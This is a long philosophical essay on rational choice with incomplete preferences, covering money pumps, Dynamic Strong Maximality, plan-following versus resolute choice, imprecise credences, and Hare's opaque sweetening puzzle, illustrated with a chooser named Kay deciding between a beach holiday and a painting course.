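The myopic chooser is safe from forcing money pumps. An exploiter would have to lead her through a series of trades that she strictly prefers to make and that leave her with something worse than she began with. This is possible only if her preferences form a cycle that includes strict preferences. She can still lose by accident, as Kay does when she exchanges twice in the souring tree.

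This is compatible with Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, which he describes as forcing. That pump works on someone who looks ahead, doesn't trust her plans, and thinks that rationality requires her to take precautions. A myopic Kay would refuse the pump's first offer, since she has six days and would get only five. Petersen's result is about what her preferences force her to do without a requirement to take precautions.

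The result for naive choosers is more surprising at first, because a naive Kay could lose a day in the first tree. But with DSM, she also checks which plans were acceptable at the start. Petersen proves that a plan acceptable now stays acceptable as long as she follows it and, conversely, that if she finds the continuation of a plan acceptable later, she would have found the whole plan acceptable earlier.

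The first half follows from strong maximality, because moving through the tree only removes options, and removing alternatives to a plan can't give Kay a new reason to rule it out. The second half follows from DSM's second condition, which rules out any newly acceptable plan if one that was acceptable all along is still available.

So a naive Kay doesn't need to predict her own choices, because her later preferences never conflict with her plans. She assumes she will be able to carry out her plan, and she is right. Petersen calls this result unsurprising when no chance is involved. Someone like Anna, whose later preferences do conflict with her plans, must predict her own choices.

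The resolute chooser is the easiest case. She picks a plan that is acceptable at the start and carries it out whatever happens, so she can't end up with an outcome she would have rejected then. Petersen doesn't give a formal proof of this.

All these choosers except the myopic one need to know what is in the tree. If Kay doesn't know that the sweetening tree contains A+, DSM lets her keep A. Petersen attributes this to her ignorance, because someone indifferent between A and B would be just as free to make the same mistake.

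### Other rules that look back

Kay got out of Gustafsson's trap earlier by following the policy of never taking an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. That policy also relies on her past. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose proposal for AI systems that accept being shut down prompted Petersen's paper, has suggested it as a reply to money-pump arguments.

In the souring tree, this policy has the same effect as DSM. In the sweetening tree, its effect depends on what counts as turning something down. If Kay keeps A today, she has been offered only the course, and she doesn't prefer it to A. The policy stops her only if she looks ahead and counts the seven days as something she would be turning down too.

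The two rules give different results if Kay makes a mistake. Suppose one travel agent offers A or B, and another offers A− or B−. Kay should go to the first, but she goes to the second by mistake and can't go back. Each option she has left is worse than one she turned down, so Thornley's policy, taken literally, forbids both. DSM allows either, because neither was acceptable at the start and so neither was more choiceworthy than the other. Someone who likes Thornley's policy could fix this by adding that Kay should follow it only when she can.

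Intransitive preferences cause a more serious difficulty. Suppose Kay has carelessly turned down w, the holiday with daily lessons, and now has to choose between z and x. Thornley's policy forbids z because she likes it less than w, but allows x because she can't rank x against w. She therefore has to take x, although she prefers z. DSM lets her take z, because x fails its first test. This conflict can't arise if her strict preferences are transitive, and Thornley's policy then gives much the same protection as DSM more simply.

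The economist Michael Mandler has proposed a rule called status quo maintenance, which needs even less memory. It is the strict rule that Kay used as a myopic chooser, by which she keeps what she has unless she strictly prefers what she is offered. If her preferences are transitive, each exchange leaves her with something better than everything she held before, so she can't trade her way into a loss. She might still look irrational to someone who saw only her choices, because she would keep A when offered B, keep B when offered A+, and exchange A for A+, which looks like a cycle. Her preferences contain no cycle, because the first two choices don't express a preference.

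We have seen that a myopic Kay who follows this rule misses out on the extra day in the sweetening tree, and she may miss out on it even if she looks ahead. She knows that if she took the course today, she would keep it next week. She has no preference for the course over her six days, so she stays where she is. She made the same mistaken first move when she kept to her plans without expecting to, but this time her prediction is correct.

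She can repair the rule by treating the plan she has adopted, instead of the holiday she holds, as the status quo. She will then stick with that plan unless she strictly prefers something else. This lets her plan to get the seven days and rely on getting them, which makes her a plan-follower.

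## Is it rational to let an earlier plan settle a later choice?

Kay can protect herself from losses by keeping to her plans. Critics of plan-following think this policy rests on a mistake about what matters, even if it is useful. By the time Kay makes her later choice, her planning and the options she gave up are in the past.

Suppose Kay has exchanged six days at the beach (A) for a painting course (B), planning to keep the course. The travel agent now offers her five days at the beach (A−) in exchange for it. Her friend Lena, who won a place on the same course in a raffle and never had a beach holiday to give up, gets the same offer. They have the same preferences, and neither prefers B to A− or A− to B. Lena can clearly take either, so why should Kay's earlier plan require her to turn down the beach?

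This objection relies on separability, the principle that only what can still happen matters to a choice. Kay can no longer get A, even by keeping the course. So if Lena may rationally take A−, Kay may too.

Separability doesn't imply that Kay should take A−, or that she will. If she always keeps the course in this situation, she does nothing that would be irrational for Lena. Gustafsson accepts this, and he thinks that keeping to a plan across a gap conflicts with separability only if rationality is supposed to require it. So defending Kay's letting her plan settle the matter doesn't show that she would be irrational if she didn't.

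### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson considers six versions of resolute choice, mainly as ways of escaping a money pump for people with cyclical preferences. For example, Alex owns a type A computer and prefers type A to type B, B to C, and C to A. A dealer first offers to go away for a dollar, then to exchange the computer for a type B, and then for a type C. The dealer stops as soon as Alex accepts an offer.

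If Alex works backwards, he sees that he would accept the type C at the end. He prefers a B to a C, so he would accept the B before that. And he would rather pay a dollar to keep his type A than have a B, so he pays. He could have kept his computer for nothing by refusing all three offers. A resolute Alex plans to do that, but he then has to refuse the type C at the end, although he ordinarily prefers it to his type A.

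| Version | What happens at the last offer | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | Alex refuses, although he prefers type C | Acting against an overall preference is irrational |
| Revision | Adopting the plan has made him prefer type A | If he needs new preferences to be safe, something was wrong with the old ones |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan has left him unable to accept | People can still abandon the plans they adopt |
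| Second-Order | A higher-level preference for being steadfast makes him refuse | That preference belongs among his overall preferences |
| Fine-Grained | He prefers keeping type A as planned to getting type C by abandoning his plan | Having made a plan is no reason to care about following it |
| Conservative | He accepts, because he prefers type C | Leaving a plan isn't irrational if one doesn't prefer to follow it |

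A defender of the Counter-Preferential Approach might say that Alex does better by following his plan than he would have without one. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that the reason no longer applies at the last offer. By then, the alternative to following the plan is a type C computer, which Alex prefers.

The Conservative Approach is a form of plan-following. It can help Kay, who has a gap in her preferences, but not Alex, because he has a strict preference at the last offer. Most of Gustafsson's objections to the other forms don't apply to Kay, because she doesn't act against a preference or acquire a new one, and she can still go to the beach.

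One of Gustafsson's objections to the Revision and Constraint Approaches also applies in part to plan-following. If adopting a plan changes what Alex will prefer or be able to do, then refusing the first offer with the plan is a different move from refusing it without one. Gustafsson says that the tree should show this extra move. An exploiter could then attach a cost to it, and if the cost were high enough, Alex would be exploitable again. Kay's plan doesn't change her preferences or options, but it does change what she will do. If she needed days of agonising to form a plan she could rely on, plan-following might not be worth it. The policy therefore works best for people who find planning easy.

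Gustafsson's objection to the Conservative Approach itself matters most for Kay. He develops it with the Precaution Money Pump, in which Kay holds A and the last offer is B−, the course with one lesson fewer. Suppose she planned to refuse everything and keep A. She never preferred this plan to ending up with B−. She presumably rejected B− only because she could have had B, the full course. She can no longer get B, so that reason no longer applies, and Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in her accepting B−. Accepting it would make her refusal of B look foolish, but he thinks the fault is in that earlier choice.

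### What Kay may do and what she may count on

Kay could accept all of this and still follow her plans. Suppose she agrees that she could rationally take A− next week, but knows from long experience that she won't. Can she rely on that knowledge when she decides whether to give up her six days?

Gustafsson's argument against the first exchange gives no weight to what Kay will in fact do later, so it implies that she can't rely on her record of keeping to her plans. This part of the argument seems easier to resist than separability. Someone who always drinks coffee after dinner can sensibly buy milk for it in the morning, even though it would be just as rational for her to drink black tea instead. If Kay keeps to her plans just as reliably, it seems odd to say that she can't take this into account.

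The difficulty comes if she takes A− after all, contrary to her own prediction. Her first choice was rational because that prediction was well founded, and her second was rational by separability, yet she lost a day by making both. Kay must either attribute the loss to bad luck or say that a series of choices can be irrational even though no choice in it is.

Some philosophers accept irrationality of this kind. In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, White (2015) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman's theory about projects such as writing a book. No single hour of work is necessary to finish the book, so a writer may make no mistake on any one occasion when she does something else. But if she never works, she has failed to take the means to her end. Gustafsson would reply, as he did about the two exchanges, that a ban on the whole series can't guide her at any moment.

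### Never acting against a preference

The simplest defence of plan-following is that it never makes Kay do anything she would prefer not to. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) shows how much this matters. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get paid, and the money will be in your account hours before you would drink it.

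David Gauthier and McClennen argue that a rational person who did well to adopt the plan would drink the toxin. They judge an action by whether it follows from the way of deliberating that best serves the person's concerns. Many people find this conclusion hard to believe, and a plan-follower doesn't have to accept it. By the afternoon she strictly prefers not to drink, which gives her a positive reason to deviate. But she can foresee this at midnight, so she can't form the intention and doesn't get the million.

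Kay wouldn't act against her preferences by keeping the course or by going to the beach, so the defence applies equally to both options. It supports her if she lets the plan settle her choice, but it gives her no reason to do so.

### The holiday puzzle

Seamus Bradley tries to supply such a reason. He starts from Brian Hedden's puzzle about a traveller who can't rank a scuba-diving holiday against a safari, even if 50 dollars is added to either one. On Monday she sees two boxes, one with tickets for the scuba-diving holiday and the other with tickets for the safari, and puts 50 dollars in one of them. On Tuesday she takes one box.

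If she puts the money in with the safari tickets and then takes the scuba tickets, she has thrown away 50 dollars, since she could have put the money in with the scuba tickets. Yet on Tuesday she has no preference between the safari with the money and the scuba holiday without it. (This tree has the same shape as the Dual-Souring Money Pump, so neither of Monday's moves is safe for her without some way of settling Tuesday's choice.)

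Bradley points out that three plausible claims can't all be true:

- Rational preferences can have gaps.
- A person may choose any maximal option.
- The traveller may not take the box without the money.

On Bradley's reading, Hedden would give up the claim about the box, while the philosophers Martin Peterson and Adam Elga would give up gaps. Bradley himself gives up the claim about maximal options. He agrees that a person may choose an option she likes at least as much as every alternative, and that she must not choose one if she strictly prefers another. But he thinks her preferences don't determine whether she may choose an option that is merely maximal, so something else could.

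He also explains how the traveller gets into difficulty. Her gap can be seen as a disagreement between several complete rankings. On Monday, every ranking puts scuba without the money below scuba with it, so none puts the plan that wastes the money first. On Tuesday, with the money already in the safari box, some of the rankings that had put scuba with the money first now put scuba without it first, because it is the best scuba option left.

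Bradley settles Tuesday's choice by distinguishing choosing, which requires a reason for one option over another, from picking, which doesn't. We pick when we take one of two identical soup cans off a shelf. He thinks that any way of picking is fine when a person likes her options equally, but that some ways are more rational than others when there is a gap in her preferences. By putting the money in the safari box, the traveller commits herself to picking that box later, even if she hasn't thought about the later choice. Bradley compares this to making an assertion, which commits a speaker to its logical consequences, including ones that haven't occurred to her.

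Bradley argues that the traveller should honour the commitment on Tuesday because she has to pick somehow, nothing counts against picking this way, and the general policy is good for her. Similarly, there may be no strong reason to exercise on a particular Tuesday, but regular exercise has benefits. The comparison is imperfect because someone who skips one workout keeps nearly all the benefits of exercising, whereas the traveller loses the whole 50 dollars the first time she breaks her policy.

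Bradley says that his theory is compatible with separability if separability applies only to choosing and not to picking. Kay and Lena would then have the same reasons for choosing, but only Kay would have a commitment that affects how she should pick. Gustafsson's principle makes no exception for picking, and he could reply that Bradley needs to justify making one.

Bradley also leaves open whether the traveller *must* keep her commitment or whether keeping it is only the recommended way to pick. If it is only recommended, breaking the commitment might not be irrational. An argument like Gustafsson's, which depends only on which later choices are not irrational, could then still succeed.

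### What plans are for

Another justification for following a plan starts from why people make plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman thinks that plans allow us to achieve complex goals, but only if we take them seriously. He therefore thinks there is a general rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as there is no problem with it.

On this view, a plan's function is to settle a question so that a person can get on with other things. Once Kay has decided to paint, she can buy brushes and arrange childcare. If she reopened the question every morning, she couldn't sensibly do either. People often can't rank careers or cities any better than Kay can rank her options, so they would struggle to organise their lives if their plans never settled such choices.

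In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Richard Holton describes a kind of intention called a resolution, which is meant to withstand the contrary desires or beliefs that a person expects to have later. On his account, someone who resolves to do something intends to do it and also intends not to let herself be deflected. Kay's plan doesn't need to be as strong as a resolution, because she doesn't have to overcome a stronger desire.

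On Bratman's view, the answer to the question about Lena is that Kay has settled what to do and Lena hasn't. But then Kay's plan matters more than the six days she gave up, so the view doesn't always agree with Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), the rule from *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*.

| Who holds the course | Under plan-following | Under DSM |
|---|---|---|
| Kay, who gave up six days and planned to keep the course | Keeps the course | Keeps the course |
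| Kay, if she gave up six days without any plan | May do either | Keeps the course |
| Lena, if she planned to keep the course | Keeps the course | May do either |
| Lena, if she had no plan | May do either | May do either |

The difference matters because one common reason for accepting separability doesn't count against plans. Hedden thinks that what is rational for a person depends only on her present state of mind. If Kay still intends to paint, that intention is part of her present state of mind, so defenders of Hedden's view can let it matter unless they also think that preferences are the only part of a person's mind that can make a choice rational. But if Kay has forgotten her plan, she is in the same position as someone who never made one.

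The second row of the table shows a weakness in plan-based views. White raises the same problem using Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can permanently turn it up by one setting and receive 10,000 dollars. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but at 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money. The usual advice is to plan where to stop and then stop there. White argues that if he never makes a plan and goes all the way to 1,000, he has clearly gone wrong, but we can't explain his mistake by pointing to a plan he abandoned.

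White instead assesses the man's choices by the plans he could reasonably have adopted. If we treat Kay the same way, she should keep the course even if she never planned to, because no reasonable plan would have taken her from six days at the beach to five. This agrees with DSM in her case but gives up Bratman's explanation, since a plan she never made can't have settled her choice.

Bratman's view also has trouble explaining why the benefits of planning should settle a particular choice. When the agent offers Kay the five days, she has already had whatever benefit her past plans could give her. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, examines arguments that people should sometimes resist temptation, against their current preferences, because they do better with a strategy that allows this. She finds that these arguments fail if preferences are the standard of rationality, as their proponents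 assume. In her view, the core requirements of decision theory apply only to people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time. If the same is true of keeping to plans, Kay has a reason to keep to hers if she wants to be steady, but we couldn't call her irrational for abandoning them if she didn't care about that.

### What counts as a positive reason?

Plan-followers keep to their plans unless they have a positive reason to deviate. Kay planned to take a painting course. If she went to the beach instead, she would see her children and get some rest, and the course offers neither. Are these positive reasons to go to the beach?

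They are certainly reasons. In the sense familiar from Joseph Raz and Broome, two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. In *When Reasons Run Out*, Jason Kay counts such cases among what he calls permissive choices, in which the facts about the options don't compel a person to choose any particular one. Raz calls this an "embarrassment of riches" because every option is worth choosing. The reasons for the course don't defeat the reasons for the beach, so we can't dismiss the latter as outweighed.

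If any advantage of the alternative counts as a positive reason, Kay may leave her plan whenever the alternative has one, and it nearly always does when there is a preferential gap between the two options. She then can't count on keeping to her plan, and she is as exposed in the souring tree as a pure sophisticate. If only an overall strict preference counts, she has no positive reason to leave, and her plan protects her.

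The permissive reading would also stop most plans from settling ties. Suppose Kay is indifferent between the Tuesday and Thursday classes because the light is better on Tuesdays and the studio is quieter on Thursdays. Whichever class she plans to attend, the other has an advantage. On this reading, her plan could settle a choice only between options alike in every way she cared about.

Rabinowicz evidently had the strict reading in mind. He expects a person to follow her plan as long as its remaining moves are no worse than her alternatives. When Anna is indifferent between the gamble, which offers a bigger prize, and the money, which is certain, he doesn't treat either advantage as a positive reason to deviate.

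He was writing about ties, however, where an option that is no worse than another is also at least as good. This doesn't hold for gaps. For Kay, the course is no worse than five days at the beach, but it isn't at least as good, so her plan protects her only if being no worse is enough.

A defender of the strict reading can point out that Kay knew about her children and her need for rest when she made her plan. Those reasons were already undefeated, and she planned to paint anyway. If she can count them again next week, she can never settle a choice like this in advance. A critic can reply that the same reasons would have justified a plan to go to the beach, and they haven't become any weaker. To explain why they no longer suffice, the defender has to say that the plan itself makes a difference.

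Ruth Chang's work offers one explanation. She thinks two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. When a person's other reasons don't settle which option to take, Chang thinks the person can create a new reason by an act of will. Bradley borrows this idea, though for him such a reason bears only on picking. If Kay puts her will behind painting, she gains a new reason to paint.

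But Kay's other reasons still won't settle the choice next week, so what stops her from creating a new reason then, in favour of the beach? Chang says we should judge choices between such options "against a background of other choices". But someone who accepts separability will ask why the background matters once it can no longer affect the outcome.

Jason Kay's own proposal also allows deviation. He argues that when people can't base a choice on what they have most reason to do, rationality permits them to go by what they simply favour. A person can choose vanilla because she likes it, even if her liking it isn't a reason. So if Kay, the chooser in the souring tree, feels like going to the beach next week, she seems free to go. A whim is a good way to settle a choice that stands alone, but in the souring tree Kay had to know today what she would feel like doing next week.

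The strict reading has a more disturbing consequence in serious cases. Suppose Abraham sets out for the mountain planning to obey God by sacrificing his son. At the foot of the mountain he has a very strong reason to turn back, but he still can't rank obeying God against saving his son, so he has no overall preference for turning back. If he follows his plan, he goes on because of an earlier decision that could just as reasonably have gone the other way. He avoids the loss that comes from setting out and then turning back, but that loss seems small compared with killing his son.

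Bradley suggests that a commitment might fade over time, or that someone might change their mind after reconsidering a weighty conflict of values. This would allow Abraham to turn back, but he then couldn't fully rely on his plan when he set out, so he would have less protection when the stakes were highest.

### When to think again

Rabinowicz and Quinn both allow that a plan can sometimes be dropped. Rabinowicz sets aside cases in which an unforeseen event makes a plan impossible or gives the person a good reason to drop it. Quinn, as White reports him, thought that a reasonable strategy still binds if the person correctly anticipated all the facts when adopting it, including their own later preferences. On that view, only new information justifies a revision.

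Suppose Kay learns that the painting teacher has left and a less experienced one will take over. If she now prefers the beach, she has a positive reason to go. If she still can't rank the two, then on the strict reading she must keep to a plan she made for a different course. It seems more sensible to let her plan afresh from where she is. She may end up with five days when she could have had six, but she didn't know about the teacher when she gave up the six days, so she couldn't have foreseen this loss.

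A change in her preferences is harder to deal with, because it might be a considered change of mind or a passing temptation. Someone may plan for years to save for retirement but briefly prefer to spend each time she could pay into her pension. That preference is strict, so plan-following lets her spend the money. To rule that out, we would need resolute choice or a reason not to treat the preference as settling what she should do. Thoma points out that if preferences aren't the ultimate standard, they can misrepresent what a person wants, and she can then resist them for ordinary reasons.

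Bratman asks whether a person will regret abandoning her plan. This helps explain the pension case, but it helps less with Kay's choice, because Kay would have no reason to regret leaving the course for the beach. So if she ought to keep the course, the reason must be the general pressure to keep to plans that Bratman describes, rather than regret.

Temptation can also cause trouble without changing Kay's preferences. She sees a poster of the sea, learns nothing from it, and wonders again whether to paint. Someone with a complete and stable ranking can safely reopen the question because she will get the same answer unless her options tie, but Kay may get a different answer each time. She can think about it as much as she likes as long as she abandons the plan only when she finds that she prefers another option overall, but if she decides from scratch, the plan no longer protects her.

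Holton's second intention, not to let oneself be deflected, might help Kay. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) questions whether such an intention can work, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so salient that any reasons behind the second intention will be insufficient. Kay has an easier task than someone who already wants to give in. But if the poster keeps her thinking about the sea long enough, she may develop a strict preference for the beach, and her plan would then no longer bind her.

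### Is this just honouring a sunk cost?

Gustafsson thinks that refusing an exchange because you could once have had something better is a mistake similar to honouring a sunk cost, such as sitting through a dull film because you paid for the ticket. He says it is irrational to pay for something when you could keep it for free, but it needn't be irrational once you no longer can.

The film-goer would rather leave, so she acts against her preference by staying. A plan-follower would leave. How much she has already paid doesn't matter to a plan-follower either. Lena's plan to keep the course settles her choice just as Kay's plan settles Kay's, although Lena gave up nothing for it.

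DSM is more open to the charge, because it requires Kay to keep the course even if she had no plan, and only because she could once have had six days at the beach. But she isn't trying to win those days back, and she gives up nothing that she prefers to the course. She needs some way to settle the choice, and if she knows that she will settle it by looking back, she can safely make the first exchange.

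Gustafsson has one more argument, aimed at people like Alex who refuse to be money-pumped on principle. Alex might say that he has no sunk cost to honour when the dealer makes the first offer, since he still has his computer. Gustafsson answers that Alex can already foresee losing the computer, because he would accept a later exchange, so he should treat it as a cost that *will* be sunk. This argument doesn't apply to Kay in the Precaution Money Pump if she can count on her plan, because she then expects to refuse every offer and still have her six days at the end.

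## Do these results survive chance and uncertain beliefs?

Kay has always known exactly where each of her plans would lead. Most people know less when they plan. They may not know how a chance event will turn out, or even how likely it is.

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga describes two bets on some claim H. Suppose H is the claim that a distant planet has life, and a bookmaker offers Sally the bets one after the other. The first bet loses her $10 if H is true and wins her $15 if it is false. The second wins her $15 if H is true and loses her $10 if it is false. Sally knows from the start that she will be offered both bets, and she learns nothing about H between the offers. She cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

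If she takes both bets, she gains $5 whether or not H is true. But suppose her evidence about the planet is so thin that her credence in H (how strongly she believes it) spans the range from 0.1 to 0.8 rather than being a single number. If H has probability p, the first bet is worth 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p dollars, and the second is worth 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10 dollars.

| What Sally takes | Expected value if p = 0.1 | Expected value if p = 0.8 |
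|---|---|---|
| First bet only | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Second bet only | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

Under a common rule for people who, like Sally, have a range of probabilities, she prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in her range. She therefore has a preferential gap between taking each bet and refusing it. She may refuse the first bet and then the second, even though taking both would guarantee her $5.

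Someone with a single credence p who maximizes expected value can't reject both bets. The first is worth taking if p is below 0.6 and the second if p is above 0.4, so at least one is always worth taking. Elga concludes that rational people have precise credences.

### A plan for both bets

A plan-follower avoids the problem by comparing whole plans. Sally prefers taking both bets to taking neither. She can't rank taking both against taking only the first, which is better if p is below 0.4, or against taking only the second, which is better if p is above 0.6. So three plans are maximal, and she rejects only the plan of refusing both bets. If she refuses the first bet, she plans to take the second, and when the bookmaker offers it she has no positive reason to change her mind.

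The proof given for Kay also covers this case. Sally finds out about H only after both choices, so each plan leads to exactly one gamble, and her strict preferences among these gambles are transitive. Gustafsson's precautionary rule would also protect her if we applied it to gambles as well as outcomes. It requires her to take the first bet, because refusing it might leave her with nothing when she could have had $5, and no possible result of taking it is worse than any possible result of refusing it.

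Elga objects to the planning reply by comparing two situations. In the first, the bookmaker offers Sally only the second bet. Anyone who allows imprecise credences will say she may refuse it. In the second, the bookmaker offers her the same bet just after she has refused the first one. Her beliefs and the amounts she could win or lose are the same in both situations, and she cares only about money. Elga finds it implausible that rationality would let her refuse the bet in the first situation but not in the second.

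This is a purer version of the comparison between Kay and Lena, because we can't suppose that Sally minds about the bet she gave up. Sally can again reply that she does keep to her plans, whether or not she has to. That protects her $5, but it doesn't fully answer Elga, whose premise is that a perfectly rational person *will* take at least one of the bets. To satisfy that premise with an imprecise credence, Sally needs the stronger claim that refusing both would be irrational, so she has to give up separability.

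### Plans with an "if" in them

When a chance event comes between two choices, a plan must cover every outcome. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* treats such a plan as a set of conditional instructions, such as "if E happens, do x; otherwise, do z". Petersen's rule, DSM, takes into account which plans were acceptable earlier. He argues that a naive chooser who uses it is still dynamically consistent as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it.

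We can see why this condition helps by representing a chooser's gaps with several utility functions, as we did for Kay. Take two plans that differ only in what she does after E. On any one of her utility functions, u, they are worth:

P(E) × u(x) + P(not E) × u(z)

P(E) × u(y) + P(not E) × u(z)

If two plans differ only in that the first gives x after E and the second gives y, the first is worth P(E) × (u(x) − u(y)) more than the second. So if E has some chance of happening, the plans compare in the same way as x and y do. If she would strictly prefer y after E, she already prefers the plan containing y and won't have adopted the other. She therefore never has a positive reason to leave a plan that was maximal at the start. Anna could have such a reason, because her preferences violate the independence axiom, which this calculation assumes.

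Petersen assumes precise beliefs throughout, so his theorems about chance don't strictly apply to Sally. But the calculation works separately for each probability in her range, as long as E has some chance on all of them and she updates them in the usual way if E happens.

The calculation fails if P(E) differs between the two plans. Petersen's example is the sequential transparent Newcomb problem, which he credits to Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus. In transparent versions of Newcomb's problem, a chooser can see into two boxes. One holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the other if he expected her to leave the thousand behind on seeing the million, and has left it empty if he expected her to take both. Suppose he is right 99 per cent of the time, and that she will take the thousand if the other box is empty.

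| Her plan if she sees the million | Chance that she sees it | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the thousand | 99% | $990,010 |
| Take the thousand too | 1% | $11,000 |

If she treats her plan as evidence of what the predictor did, she initially prefers to leave the thousand. Once she has seen the million, its probability no longer matters to her, and she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. So a naive chooser plans to leave the thousand and then takes it. DSM can't prevent this because it never requires anyone to act against a preference.

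A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would take the thousand. Petersen claims that sophisticated choice with DSM and splitting achieves dynamic consistency even in problems like this one, meaning that she will carry out the plan she settles on. But this doesn't win her the million. Someone with complete preferences who chose in the same way would do no better, so the guarantee is only that gaps in her preferences don't make things worse for her.

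### Changing plans after a coin toss

DSM lets a chooser switch between acceptable plans, which is harmless in trees without chance events but can have an odd result when a tree includes a coin toss.

Suppose the travel agent will toss a coin. If it lands heads, Kay will choose between six days at the beach (A) and the painting course with an extra lesson (B+). If it lands tails, she will choose between the ordinary course (B) and seven days at the beach (A+).

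| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always the improved option | B+ | A+ |
| Always the beach | A | A+ |
| Always the course | B+ | B |
| Always the ordinary option | A | B |

Before the toss, the last plan offers an even chance of A or B, and the first plan offers an even chance of A+ or B+. The first plan is worth more on all of Kay's utility functions, so she rejects the last. The other three plans are acceptable.

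If the coin lands heads, Kay may take A, as she would if she always went to the beach. If it lands tails, she may take B, as she would if she always chose the course. DSM thus seems to let her take the ordinary option however the coin lands, although she rejected the plan of doing so. A plan-follower can't end up in this position, because she settles on one acceptable plan and keeps to it.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* concludes that DSM leads only to plans that were acceptable at the start. In this tree, that is true of whatever Kay actually does, because the coin lands only one way and her choice then fits an acceptable plan. But it isn't true of what she is disposed to do across both outcomes of the coin.

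It is hard to say whether this is a fault. After the toss, Kay never prefers the option she passed up to the one she took. Her only complaint is that her dispositions gave her worse chances before the toss, and philosophers disagree about whether that matters.

### Two opaque boxes

The disagreement is about opaque sweetening, a puzzle from Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010). Someone tosses a coin out of Kay's sight to decide which of two boxes will hold a beach holiday and which the painting course. He then adds a dollar to the right-hand box while she watches. She can't see what else is in the boxes, and she may take one box.

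| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Beach and $1 | Course and $1 |
| Left box | Course | Beach |

She is obviously permitted to take the right box. Hare asks whether she is required to, and finds strong arguments on both sides, which Bales and colleagues set out.

If Kay could look inside, she would have no preference between the boxes, whichever way the coin had landed. She knows this, so it seems she may defer to her better-informed self and take either. On the other hand, the dollar is a reason to take the right box, and she knows of no reason to take the left one.

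Hare also compares the puzzle with a simpler one. Suppose there is a single box, which holds the holiday or the course depending on a coin toss, and Kay can take it with or without a dollar. She should clearly take the dollar. With the dollar, she has an even chance of "beach and $1" or "course and $1", as she would with the right box. Without it, her chances are the same as with the left box. So if the chances an option offers determine whether she may choose it, she has to take the right box.

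Hare develops the second side of the argument into a theory called prospectism. A coherent completion of Kay's preferences fills in the gaps without changing any preference she already has. According to prospectism, she may choose an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent completion. The expected utility of the right box is half the utility of "beach and $1" plus half the utility of "course and $1". The expected utility of the left box is half the utility of "beach" plus half the utility of "course". The right box has the higher expected utility on every completion, so prospectism does not permit her to take the left one.

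### Never worse in any state

Bales and his co-authors reject prospectism because it conflicts with a principle they call Competitiveness, which says that a person may always choose a competitive option. An option is competitive if, however the world turns out, its result isn't worse than any alternative's. Both boxes are competitive because Kay can't rank the beach against the course, with or without the dollar.

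The principle is related to dominance reasoning, and Bales and his co-authors limit it to states whose probability doesn't depend on the choice. Without this restriction, it would support a fatalist who hears an air-raid siren and reasons that he will either die or survive, and that either way he would rather not spend the night in a shelter. He ignores that the shelter improves his chance of surviving. Petersen's condition on plans excludes the same kind of dependence.

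They reply to the argument about the dollar by denying that Kay can add up her reasons item by item. In their counterexample, a charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It then adds a dollar to the right box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to each box.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Suit voucher, suit and $1 | Casual voucher and $1 |
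| Left box | Casual voucher and suit | Suit voucher |

Each box offers the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right box offers a dollar. But if the recipient strongly prefers the combination of the casual voucher and the suit to everything else on offer, he should take the left box, the only one that might contain both. This is a good objection to counting reasons separately, but not to prospectism, which compares whole outcomes and would also recommend the left box if his preference is strong enough.

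Their reply to the single-box comparison is more of a problem for prospectism. Suppose a die replaces the coin. In the single-box case, the box holds the holiday if the die lands six and the course otherwise, and Kay should still take the dollar. In the two-box case, the holiday is in the right box only on a six, so the left box offers a 5/6 chance of the holiday and the right box only 1/6. On some completions the holiday is worth so much more than the course that the left box is better, so prospectism lets Kay take either box.

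We can work out how quickly the requirement disappears. If the right box holds the holiday with probability q, its expected utility exceeds that of the left box by:

u(dollar) + (2q − 1) × (u(beach) − u(course))

On one of the two utility functions we gave Kay earlier, the beach is worth ten more than the course, and on the other it is worth ten less. If a dollar is worth 0.1 on both, she must take the right box only when q is between 0.495 and 0.505. Bales and his co-authors say that the odds must be perfectly balanced, which is correct if the completions put no limit on how much more one item can be worth than the other.

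Bales and his co-authors also consider a rule with the same form as Gustafsson's precautionary rule, which compares the possible outcomes of each option and ignores their probabilities. The rule would rule out the left box regardless of how the items were distributed, but they reject it because it would sometimes forbid every option.

Prospectism also runs into trouble if Kay applies it afresh at each node, because she could then make both exchanges in the souring tree, justifying each by a different completion. In *Ensemble Prospectism*, Kaivanto (2016) proposes a refinement based on the whole set of completions and says it is immune to a "weak money pump argument" that Martin Peterson raised against Hare. A plan-follower can use the original theory to choose a plan and then keep to that plan. Bales and his co-authors set sequences of choices aside, so their argument for Competitiveness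 doesn't settle which approach is safer over time.

### Can chance make preferences intransitive?

In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) discusses a similar principle about preference, the Never Worse Principle, under which you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. He argues that any plausible decision theory for people with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys this principle.

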